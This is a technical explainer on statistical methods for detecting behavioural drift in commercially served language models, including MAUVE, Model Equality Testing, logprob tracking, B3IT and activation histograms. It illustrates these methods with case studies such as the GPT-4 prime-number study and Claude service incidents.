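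and calculates two Kullback–Leibler divergences, KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R). The first is large if people often write texts that the model rarely produces, and the second if the model often produces texts that people rarely write. As with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, empty clusters cause no infinite values. Each λ gives one point on a curve,

(e^(−c·KL(P‖R)), e^(−c·KL(Q‖R))),

where c is a scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve, which is 1 for identical histograms and close to 0 for very different ones.

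In the three-outcome example from the start, refusals doubled from 10% to 20% and the histogram intersection was 0.90. With c = 5 and λ = ½, the point on the curve is (0.94, 0.95), and the area under the whole curve is about 0.99. The guide to the *MAUVE* package advises increasing c if all scores are close to 1, and using the score only for relative comparisons with identical settings. A fixed limit like those for PSI would therefore make little sense.

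A model's MAUVE score depends on the rule for picking each token as well as on the model's weights, and a provider can change that rule without retraining the model. Pillutla and colleagues tested several rules on the smallest GPT-2 and compared the output with human text. The score was 0.655 when the model drew from all tokens according to their probabilities, 0.906 when it drew only from the most likely ones, and 0.019 when it always took the single most likely token, which produces repetitive text.

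The MAUVE paper checked the score against the judgements of 214 crowd workers, who compared texts from eight combinations of model size and sampling rule. MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.857 with the workers' ranking of how human the texts seemed. The correlation for perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable a text is, was 0.810. With only eight combinations, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can produce that gap.

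To detect drift, an analyst can compare the new version's texts with the old version's instead of with human ones. Comparing each version with human text and subtracting the scores would be less reliable, because two versions can differ from human writing by the same amount but in different ways.

### How many clusters

*Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) analysed how the number of clusters affects the error in the estimated divergence. The analysis mainly used the frontier integral, a measure closely related to MAUVE that averages the two divergences over all mixtures. Wide clusters make the distributions look more alike than they are, as the merging inequality implies, while small samples make them look more different, partly because some clusters stay empty by chance.

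With n texts from each source and k clusters, the expected error is at most about

√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first two terms come from sampling and the last from clustering. When k is much smaller than n, the middle term is negligible, and setting √(k/n) equal to 1/k gives k = n^(1/3). This is the same rate as for drawing a histogram, since the aim is again an accurate estimate. In simulations with two-dimensional data, Liu and colleagues compared the square, cube, fourth and fifth roots of n. The cube root was clearly the best from about 10,000 observations upwards.

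For 5,000 texts the cube root is about 17, while MAUVE uses 500 clusters. The two numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the theory doesn't specify the constant and its 1/k term assumes an ideal grouping. In that grouping, all the texts in a cluster have a similar ratio of probabilities under the two distributions, so merging them loses little information. K-means groups texts by their embeddings and doesn't use these ratios, so it may need far more clusters to separate the same differences. MAUVE's main task was also ranking models, which, as with Swain and Ballard's objects, tolerates more error than a drift verdict.

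For an unchanged model, with 5,000 texts from each version and equally common clusters, the expected total variation distance from the noise formula is about 0.03 with 17 clusters and about 0.18 with 500. With 500 clusters and c = 5, the MAUVE score would be about 0.97. This is lower than the 0.99 for the real change in refusals above, so the unchanged model would appear to have drifted more.

The software guide recommends one cluster for every ten texts and at least a few thousand texts from each source. It warns that smaller samples make the two sources look more similar, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. The cluster rule probably explains the disagreement. The noise grows with k/n, so it hardly depends on n if k is always n/10. Smaller samples then mainly produce fewer, wider clusters, which hide more of the real difference between the sources.

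Liu and colleagues also tried smoothing, which adds a small constant to the count in every cluster. It generally reduced the error, especially when there were nearly as many clusters as texts. They suggest adding one half as a rule of thumb.

Pillutla and colleagues later adopted this constant and tested which other parts of MAUVE matter. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other f-divergences gave exactly the same ranking of models. They also tried estimates that don't need clusters, based on nearest neighbours or on a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. These showed the same general trends but were slightly worse at identifying the best sampling settings, so they still recommended clustering as the default. The choice of embedding mattered much more. Most language models and simple word vectors gave useful embeddings, but comparing the strings of characters directly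 did not show the expected trends.

### What the clusters capture

Clusters worked well, but apparently not for the reason that MAUVE's designers gave. In theory MAUVE measures a divergence between two distributions over texts, and the clusters only approximate it. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, split the divergence into two parts:

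KL between texts = KL between clusters + average KL within clusters.

As with any binning, the divergence computed from clusters is only a lower bound on the full divergence, because MAUVE does not measure differences within a cluster. The bound can be far below the full value. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to its own texts, using either the clusters or a simple model of word sequences. The word-sequence estimates correlated strongly with the true probabilities, while the cluster estimates correlated negatively.

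Even so, all five divergences that Pimentel and colleagues tested agreed better with the crowd workers' judgements when computed on clusters. Two older and simpler divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's area under a curve. The researchers concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons", because its success came from the clusters, not from the new divergence.

They then tested which properties of text the clusters are sensitive to. They took 5,000 human-written articles, used half as the reference, and compared it with the other half, both unaltered, as a null test, and altered. Shuffling the words of each text, or deleting common function words such as "that" and "so", produced a large divergence. Swapping the first halves of articles with one another, which made them incoherent, also raised the divergence.

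Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, less than cutting the texts to a third of their length. Measured by clusters, this ungrammatical text was closer to human writing than the output of the largest GPT-2 was.

An auditor could therefore miss a fault that any reader would notice at once. The clusters also depend on the texts they are fitted to. Clusters fitted to general web text predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but predicting topic or author well required clusters fitted to texts that differed mainly in topic or author. If a change affects only a small share of responses, it may not influence the clusters enough to get its own cluster.

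These experiments used GPT-2 models from 2019, so they give little guidance on how well clusters would separate two versions of a current model.

### The prime-number test of GPT-4

Sorting answers into right and wrong requires no embeddings, but the analyst still has to choose what to count. In 2023 OpenAI offered dated March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so customers knew that the models had changed but not how. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave each version 500 numbers and asked whether each was prime, telling it to think step by step before answering yes or no.

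GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and its average response shrank from 821 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many users at the time suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, and the fall in its accuracy seemed to confirm this.

But Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite" (not prime). When they gave the models 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were guessing and were about equally bad at the task.

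Chen and colleagues revised their study to include 500 primes and 500 composites. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The following table shows its answers, with June numbers from the revised study and March numbers that assume accuracy on the primes was still 97.6%.

| True class | March: "prime" | March: "composite" | June: "prime" | June: "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
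| 500 primes | 488 | 12 | 12 | 488 |
| 500 composites | 148 | 352 | 1 | 499 |

Different choices of cells support different verdicts:

| What the analyst counts | March | June | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | The ability has collapsed |
| Correct answers on composites | 70.4% | 99.8% | The ability has greatly improved |
| Correct answers on both | 84.0% | 51.1% | The model has fallen to the level of guessing |
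| "Composite" answers on both | 36.4% | 98.7% | The model has a new default answer |

All four rows are accurate and show that behaviour changed. An analyst needs both classes to separate a change of default answer from a change in the ability to tell primes from composites. In March, GPT-4 answered "prime" for 97.6% of primes and 29.6% of composites, a gap of 68 percentage points. In June the gap was about 2 points.

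The revised numbers therefore don't support the claim that all the models were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised study included easier numbers such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3, though the March version called it prime. The March version appeared to guess on hard composites but often gave the right answer on easier ones.

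### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with some prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Capabilities come mainly from the long and expensive first phase of training, which providers don't repeat for the same model. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress an ability. A fall in accuracy on one prompt therefore shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether another prompt would restore the old result.

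Other results in the revised study fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 count the "happy numbers" in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1.) Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% when it didn't. The June version had mostly stopped benefiting from the instruction, and it ignored the instruction on the prime questions. Even on those questions, it may have kept some ability, since 12 of its 13 "prime" answers were right.

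For programming, the direction of the change depended on how success was defined. When its code was run exactly as written, GPT-4 solved 52% of 50 problems in March and 10% in June. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed all text that wasn't code, the success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. With only 50 problems, this improvement could be chance (p is about 0.07 if the two sets of results are treated as independent), but the fall to 10% could not.

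An even smaller difference produced the most extreme result. In one test, GPT-4 had to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets. The share of responses counted as following this instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the June version capitalized the first letter and "Yes" counted as a failure.

A person would barely notice such a change, but it can break a program that accepts only the lower-case word. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability, because prompts and programs that used to work may stop working. The original study thus gave good evidence of drift, its stated subject. Its prime-number test could not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, although many readers took it that way.

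Daily measurements from the same year show that such a change can be abrupt. For *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions three times a day to gpt-3.5-turbo, a name under which OpenAI served its latest version of GPT-3.5. They scored each answer by the share of its words that also appeared in a reference answer. The average was 0.296 in the seven weeks up to 27 June and 0.246 in the seven weeks after, a difference of 142 standard errors.

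They also compared the two halves of each stable period, which amounts to a null test. The halves differed by 1.0 and 0.2 standard errors, so random variation cannot explain the step in late June. The score doesn't show whether the answers became worse, since a good answer can use different words from the reference.

### Changes that cancel out in a histogram

Even with a balanced set of questions and a sensible choice of outcomes, opposite changes can still cancel out. Suppose an old version refuses 20 of 100 prompts, and a new version answers those and refuses 20 others:

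| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 60 | 20 |
| Old version refuses | 20 | 0 |

Both histograms show 80 answers and 20 refusals. The intersection is 1, and PSI, chi-square and the earth mover's distance are all 0, although 40 outcomes changed. The new version might now help with 20 dangerous requests and refuse 20 harmless ones.

When each prompt is either refused or not, the two histograms limit how many prompts can have changed outcome. If one version refuses a share p of the prompts and the other a share q, and p + q is at most 1, the share that changed outcome lies between |p − q| and p + q. The lower limit is the total variation distance between the histograms. If both versions refuse 20% of the prompts, anywhere from 0 to 40% can have changed outcome, and testing more prompts would not narrow this range.

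The remedy is to compare the two versions prompt by prompt and count the disagreements, as *RADE* does. This count also treats randomness as drift, so Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to measure the randomness. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose an answer to each of 1,506 opinion poll questions. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%.

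These baselines can do more than show that 27% is unusually high. For a single question, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that the old and the new version choose answer i. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², two runs of the new version with probability 1 − Σqᵢ², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

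½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

This is 0 only if both versions choose every answer with the same probability. It is 1, its maximum, if each version always gives a single answer and the two answers differ. Instead of counting disagreements, the corrected measure compares the versions' small answer histograms for each question, so randomness alone no longer counts as drift.

For the opinion questions, the average is 27 − 4.9, or about 22 percentage points. No question can contribute more than 100 points, so apart from sampling error, the distribution of answers must have changed for at least 22% of the questions, or about 330. A single histogram of the chosen options would have been almost meaningless, because option A stands for a different opinion in every question.

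Paired comparison also reveals changes in answers when accuracy is nearly stable. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, while 27.9% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues infer that the June versions corrected some errors and made new ones. For GPT-4, at most 8.2% of answers could have gone from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right, and both numbers are lower if some answers went from one wrong option to another. Randomness may also explain some of the changed answers, as it did for the opinion questions.

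To make such a comparison, an auditor has to save the old version's answers to the same prompts before the provider withdraws that version. The auditor also still has to choose the bins. Chen and colleagues compared only the final answers, since the wording of the reasoning before them can vary between runs. If an auditor compared complete texts, nearly every long response would count as changed, and the baselines would be almost as high as the disagreement between versions.

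## 2024 to 2026: testing whether a served model has changed

An auditor can compare complete texts by measuring how similar two responses are instead of checking whether they are identical. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this idea in a test for customers who suspect that a hosting company has altered a model. The customer collects one sample of responses from the company's API and another from a reference, such as the published weights or the same API at an earlier date.

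### Model Equality Testing: partial matches between texts

A histogram with one bin per possible response would need more than 16 billion bins even for two-token responses from Llama 3, because the model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two responses have the same token, a similarity score called the Hamming kernel. If each word is one token, "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three of four positions.

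The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let y and y′ be two responses from the old version and z and z′ two from the new one, all to the same prompt. With k for the kernel and E for an average over random responses,

MMD = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z).

The first two terms measure how similar each version's responses are to one another, and the third measures how similar they are to the other version's responses. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. A permutation test shows how large the MMD gets by chance.

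The MMD is closer to a histogram comparison than it looks. With a kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², with one bin per text. That is twice the corrected measure of disagreement from the opinion-poll example. With the Hamming kernel, it reduces to

MMD = Σⱼ Σₜ (pⱼₜ − qⱼₜ)²,

where pⱼₜ and qⱼₜ are the two versions' shares of responses with token t at position j. The test therefore replaces one enormous histogram of texts with a separate histogram of tokens for each position. Whole texts rarely repeat, but tokens at a given position often do.

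However, the test ignores how tokens combine. Suppose the old version answers "yes, always" half the time and "no, never" the other half, while the new one answers "yes, never" and "no, always" equally often. Both positions have the same histogram as before, so the MMD is 0. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the changes providers commonly make tend to change the histograms at individual positions too.

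They checked this on five open models, which they quantised or watermarked (a watermark nudges the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text). Each test used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. Chi-square and other tests with one bin per text had less power, and their power fell quickly as the responses grew from 1 to 50 tokens and stopped repeating. The Hamming test had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

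The test also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples. This worked even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor does not have to guess what a provider trained on.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) for four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights that Meta had published. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI had disclosed that it quantised models, but its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which did not see the results before publication.)

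These failures show that an endpoint differed from the published weights, but not whether it had changed over time. An auditor would have to repeat the sampling to test for that. One audit cost less than a dollar, but auditing many endpoints frequently would become expensive.

### Logprobs give the heights of the bins

A model's next-token probabilities are the true bin heights in a histogram of next tokens. When an API returns only text, each request gives the auditor one random draw, which adds one count to one bin, so the auditor has to repeat the request many times to estimate the heights. Logprobs give the heights directly, at least for the most likely tokens.

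Comparing logprobs can require far fewer responses than counting sampled tokens. Suppose a token's probability rises from 50% to 52%. An auditor who counts sampled tokens needs about 9,800 responses per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. The same change raises the token's logprob by 0.039. If the logprob fluctuates between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, an auditor who compares logprobs needs only about six responses per version.

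The logprob tracking of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues uses this advantage. It sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method assigns it the lowest logprob on that list. With āᵢ and b̄ᵢ for the average logprob of token i in the two samples, and m for the number of tokens observed, the statistic is

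S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

This resembles the total variation distance, but it compares the logarithms of bin heights, so rare tokens count as much as common ones. A token whose probability triples from 0.01% to 0.03% contributes 1.1, the same as one that goes from 30% to 90%, although a user would almost never notice the first change and would notice the second at once.

To compare methods, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small, known changes to open models. They made 58 variants of each of five models by training them for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise. They then ran 1,000 comparisons of each variant with its original, and 1,000 null tests of each original against itself.

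They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a variant gets a higher statistic than a randomly chosen null test. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The baselines were Model Equality Testing and the 100 algebra questions described earlier.

| Method | Data from each response | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
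|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Right or wrong | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one response per prompt every hour. The 95% confidence intervals for logprob tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. But logprob tracking was far more sensitive to small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in 1,000 was missing, while the algebra questions reached it only when one in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

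The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, gave an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest. All three methods were poor at detecting changes made by low-rank adaptation, a form of training that takes less compute than ordinary training and alters the weights much less.

### 37 suspected changes and no ground truth

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then sampled 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

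This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to be more stable. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The rule is much stricter than the laboratory test. When S is 1.0, the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule probably missed many smaller changes. Some of the 37 may not have involved the model itself. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

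Nobody outside the providers knows what changed, so outsiders cannot calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Providers can also obstruct the method without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which raised the cost of a one-token test. A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognise the test prompt "x" and return saved logprobs, but longer or more varied prompts would make this harder.

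### B3IT: prompts on a boundary

Most endpoints return no logprobs. Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, needs only the text of one token. It gets its sensitivity from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. If the model's raw scores for two tokens differ by a gap g, then at temperature T

ratio of their probabilities = e^(g/T).

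At temperature 0, the model should always return the token with the higher score. The table assumes that only two tokens are possible and shows how the leading token's share changes when a small update to the model widens the gap between their scores by 0.01.

| Temperature | Gap grows from 0 to 0.01 | Gap grows from 1 to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.25% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | 99.995% to 99.996% |
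| 0.01 | 50% to 73% | 100% to 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | 100% to 100% |

Lowering the temperature magnifies the change if the most likely tokens start out tied, and erases it if one is clearly more likely than the rest. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues proved this in general for very small changes to a model's weights. As the temperature approaches 0, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if two or more tokens are tied for most likely, for almost every direction in which the weights can change. If a single token is most likely, the ratio falls to 0. They call this sharp split a phase transition.

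A bin boundary works in the same way. In the earlier example, 60 scores moved from 0.49 to 0.51, and a boundary at 0.50 made that trivial shift look like strong evidence of change. Decoding at temperature 0 also puts every gap into one of two bins, with the boundary at zero. A prompt whose gap is close to zero therefore exaggerates tiny changes, which makes it useful for detecting whether behaviour has changed but poor for measuring how much.

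Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and fluctuations between requests produce many near-ties that behave like them. To find prompts with near-ties, B3IT sends random short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. Later it takes three new responses to each of five prompts, calculates each prompt's total variation distance from its reference, and averages the five distances.

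The test needs several prompts because three responses per prompt are a very small sample. If two tokens are equally likely, all three responses agree a quarter of the time even if the model has not changed, which gives a distance of 0.5. This happens by chance on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests.

On TinyChange variants of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best competing method without logprobs, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT could detect a single step of training with an AUC of 0.87.

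Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 low-cost commercial endpoints. For 23 days they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection, and they found 8 lasting changes. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. If two tokens are equally common and one then takes over completely, the distance is exactly 0.5, so this rule may have missed some real changes.

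One detection has a public explanation. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method therefore detected a real change, though not a silent one. Two other detections may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model, and the rest have no known cause.

Two other tests require the reference model's weights, so an auditor can't use them on a closed model. *DiFR* (2025) describes the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which checks where an API's response falls among about 100 responses from the auditor's own copy, ranked by the probability that copy assigns them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. A stricter test gives both models the same random seed, so the auditor can compare individual tokens instead of distributions.

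### When a fault affects only some requests

All these tests work best when a change affects every request, but the faults in Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 affected only some. According to a copy of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, the first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, and a change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the problem worse on 29 August. The affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% on 31 August. Anthropic deployed its first fixes between 2 and 4 September and finished on 18 September.

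There is a limit to how visible such a fault can be in a histogram. Let P be the distribution of normal responses, R that of faulty ones, and ε the share of requests affected. Customers as a whole then receive the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

In each bin, qᵢ = (1 − ε)pᵢ + εrᵢ. Since rᵢ cannot be negative, qᵢ is at least (1 − ε)pᵢ, and so is pᵢ. The smaller of the two is therefore also at least (1 − ε)pᵢ, and adding up all bins gives

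intersection ≥ 1 − ε.

The intersection could not fall below 0.84 at the peak or below 0.992 in early August, whatever was measured and however it was binned. These limits apply to the true shares, and a sample's intersection can be lower by chance.

The score would fall as low as 0.84 only if every faulty response landed in a bin where normal responses never fall. With 200 responses per sample and 10 bins, an unchanged model typically scores about 0.88, so even this worst case at the peak would barely stand out. In early August, an auditor would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one affected response.

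Most faulty responses probably looked fairly normal. Suppose a model fails 30% of coding tasks, and the fault raises the failure rate to 50% on the 16% of tasks it affects. The overall failure rate rises to 33.2%, so the histogram intersection with two bins, "pass" and "fail", is 0.968. An auditor would need about 3,300 responses per version for an 80% chance of detecting this change. Finer bins would help only if they separated faulty responses from normal ones better than "pass" and "fail" do.

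The bound applies to Anthropic's traffic as a whole, and individual customers could have a very different experience. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, points out that the routing was "sticky", meaning that a session sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. A customer in such a session could get nearly all faulty responses, while most other customers got none. An auditor who sent every request in one session might see either extreme. A permutation test would also be misleading in that case, because it treats the responses as independent. Spreading the requests over several accounts and times of day would give a better picture of the whole service.

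### Changed behaviour under fixed names in 2026

A change can also affect one product but not another that runs the same model. This happened in April 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in the products built around the model, and none in the API or the machines that run the model. An auditor who tested Claude only through the API could have missed all three.

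One of the three was the added instruction that lowered an evaluation score by 3%. InfoQ (2026) reports that the instruction limited final responses to 100 words, and that weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality before the launch. A histogram of word counts with a boundary at 100 would probably have shown the effect on length immediately. One wide bin from 0 to 300 words could have hidden most of that effect, and neither choice of bins would have shown that quality had suffered.

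*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 under an identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. In June and August, Huang repeated 768 trials with yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas. With reasoning turned off, the effect of the order in which the two answers appeared fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091. The effect of asking whether the model approves instead of whether it opposes stayed at 0.273, so an auditor who tracked only that measure would have missed the change.

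Other signs of change support the first result. When Huang requested a small amount of reasoning, the model's written reasoning shrank from 279 characters to none, and the model began refusing to answer two dilemmas about animals. The estimate for the order effect comes from only 11 groups of matched questions, but two larger comparisons found reductions of 41% and 48%.

The cause remains unknown. Anthropic's promise covers the weights and configuration, but Anthropic can still change the software that routes requests, filters them for safety and samples the output. The prompts were also not quite identical, because Huang used a command-line program that added the current date and its own version number to every request. These additions were part of the model's input, though they probably had little influence.

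The evidence for a change in GPT-4o is much weaker. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to judge another model's answers. Liu's program gave more weight to answering strategies that GPT-4o preferred. Liu then measured how much a preference learned on one type of task carried over to another. In May 2026, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June it was exactly 0 in all eight, and Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

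However, Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and the reseller could have changed something. When Liu repeated the experiment through another reseller on 27 June, the effect was again strong, at about 1. An exact zero in eight random runs also suggests a technical failure. The strategies' weights all start equal, so the measure would be zero if they never changed, for example because the program could not read GPT-4o's replies. Liu excluded one other GPT-4o result as a data error because both its accuracy and its measure of preference were zero.

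In a third case, described by Kaplan (2026) in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at a newer version, so the reversal does not mean that the company changed a model it had promised to keep fixed.

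Ordinary randomness is another possible explanation, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues for measuring it first. Huang measured it in other models by repeating identical prompts days or weeks apart. The answers agreed 97.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A 10% disagreement rate would therefore be a clear sign of change in either Claude model, but not in Luna, which already disagrees with itself more often than that.

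### Whether users need to know about every change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because such changes can make research impossible to reproduce. They see logprob tracking as a cheap first check that auditors can use to decide when to run a more expensive investigation. This makes sense for researchers who need the same model throughout an experiment, and for regulators who approved a particular version.

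Most other users would find many of the alarms irrelevant. A company that uses a model to sort emails cares whether the model still sorts them correctly, and a different logprob after the letter "x" is weak evidence of that. Distances between whole responses are only somewhat more informative. In Gao and colleagues' coding test, the MMD between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs had a high MMD but similar accuracy, often because both endpoints did badly and made different mistakes.

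A company could instead decide in advance how much change it can tolerate in an outcome it cares about, then measure that outcome. Kaplan's method does this for traits such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. It starts with a null test, estimates the smallest shift it can reliably detect, and, if it detects no change, reports how large a change it could have missed.

Reporting that last number helps prevent the common mistake of treating a failure to detect a change as proof that nothing changed. Suppose a model refuses 10% of 1,000 requests in both June and August. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is ±2.6 percentage points, so the refusal rate could have risen by a quarter without the test detecting it. With 10,000 requests each time, the interval narrows to about ±0.8 points. A company that can tolerate a change of one point could then reasonably keep using the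 model, even if logprob tracking had detected a change.

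## 2025 to 2026: comparing activations, and shifts that answers do not show

Anyone who has the weights of both versions can compare activations as well as answers. Comparing the weight files is enough to tell whether the model changed, without a statistical test. Comparing activations can help with the harder question of how it changed, including in ways that its answers do not show.

### How to build an activation histogram

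Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers long. Researchers call each position in that list a neuron or a channel. To compare two versions of a model, the analyst picks a layer and a token, often the last one in the prompt, and runs both versions on the same set of prompts. With 200 prompts, each neuron has 200 values from the old version and 200 from the new one, which the analyst sorts into the same bins.

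These values have almost no sampling noise. A model computes the activations for a prompt before it randomly samples the first token of its answer, so two runs of an unchanged model give nearly identical histograms, even with many bins. But even harmless further training moves most activations a little, and if the bins are narrow enough, these small shifts reduce the histogram intersection to almost 0. A null test on the unchanged model therefore gives the analyst little idea of how much change is normal, and a harmless update is a better baseline.

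### A few huge values can stretch the grid

In many language models, a handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured about 40,000 activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B for a short text:

| Rank by size | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 |
| 5th | 157 |
| 10th | 46 |
| 100th | 10.6 |
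| Median | 0.2 |

If an analyst divides the range from 0 to 2,622 into 50 equal bins, each bin is about 52 wide, and at least 39,991 of the 40,000 values fall into the first. Even if every activation outside the top ten doubled, the histogram intersection would stay above 0.997. Separating a value of 0.2 from one of 0.4 would take about 13,000 equal bins.

LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023, but Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, still describe massive activations as pervasive. They traced these values to a single channel in the input to one part of the network. The massive activations appear when that channel's value goes far enough in one direction.

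Quantile bins solve the problem of the stretched grid, but they can hide a change to the massive activations themselves. When Sun and colleagues set these few values to zero in one layer, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their usual averages did no harm. A change to four values out of 40,000 can lower the intersection by at most 0.0001, wherever the analyst puts the boundaries, because a pooled histogram counts every activation equally even though the network depends on some far more than others. Analysts can compare the massive activations directly because there are so few of them.

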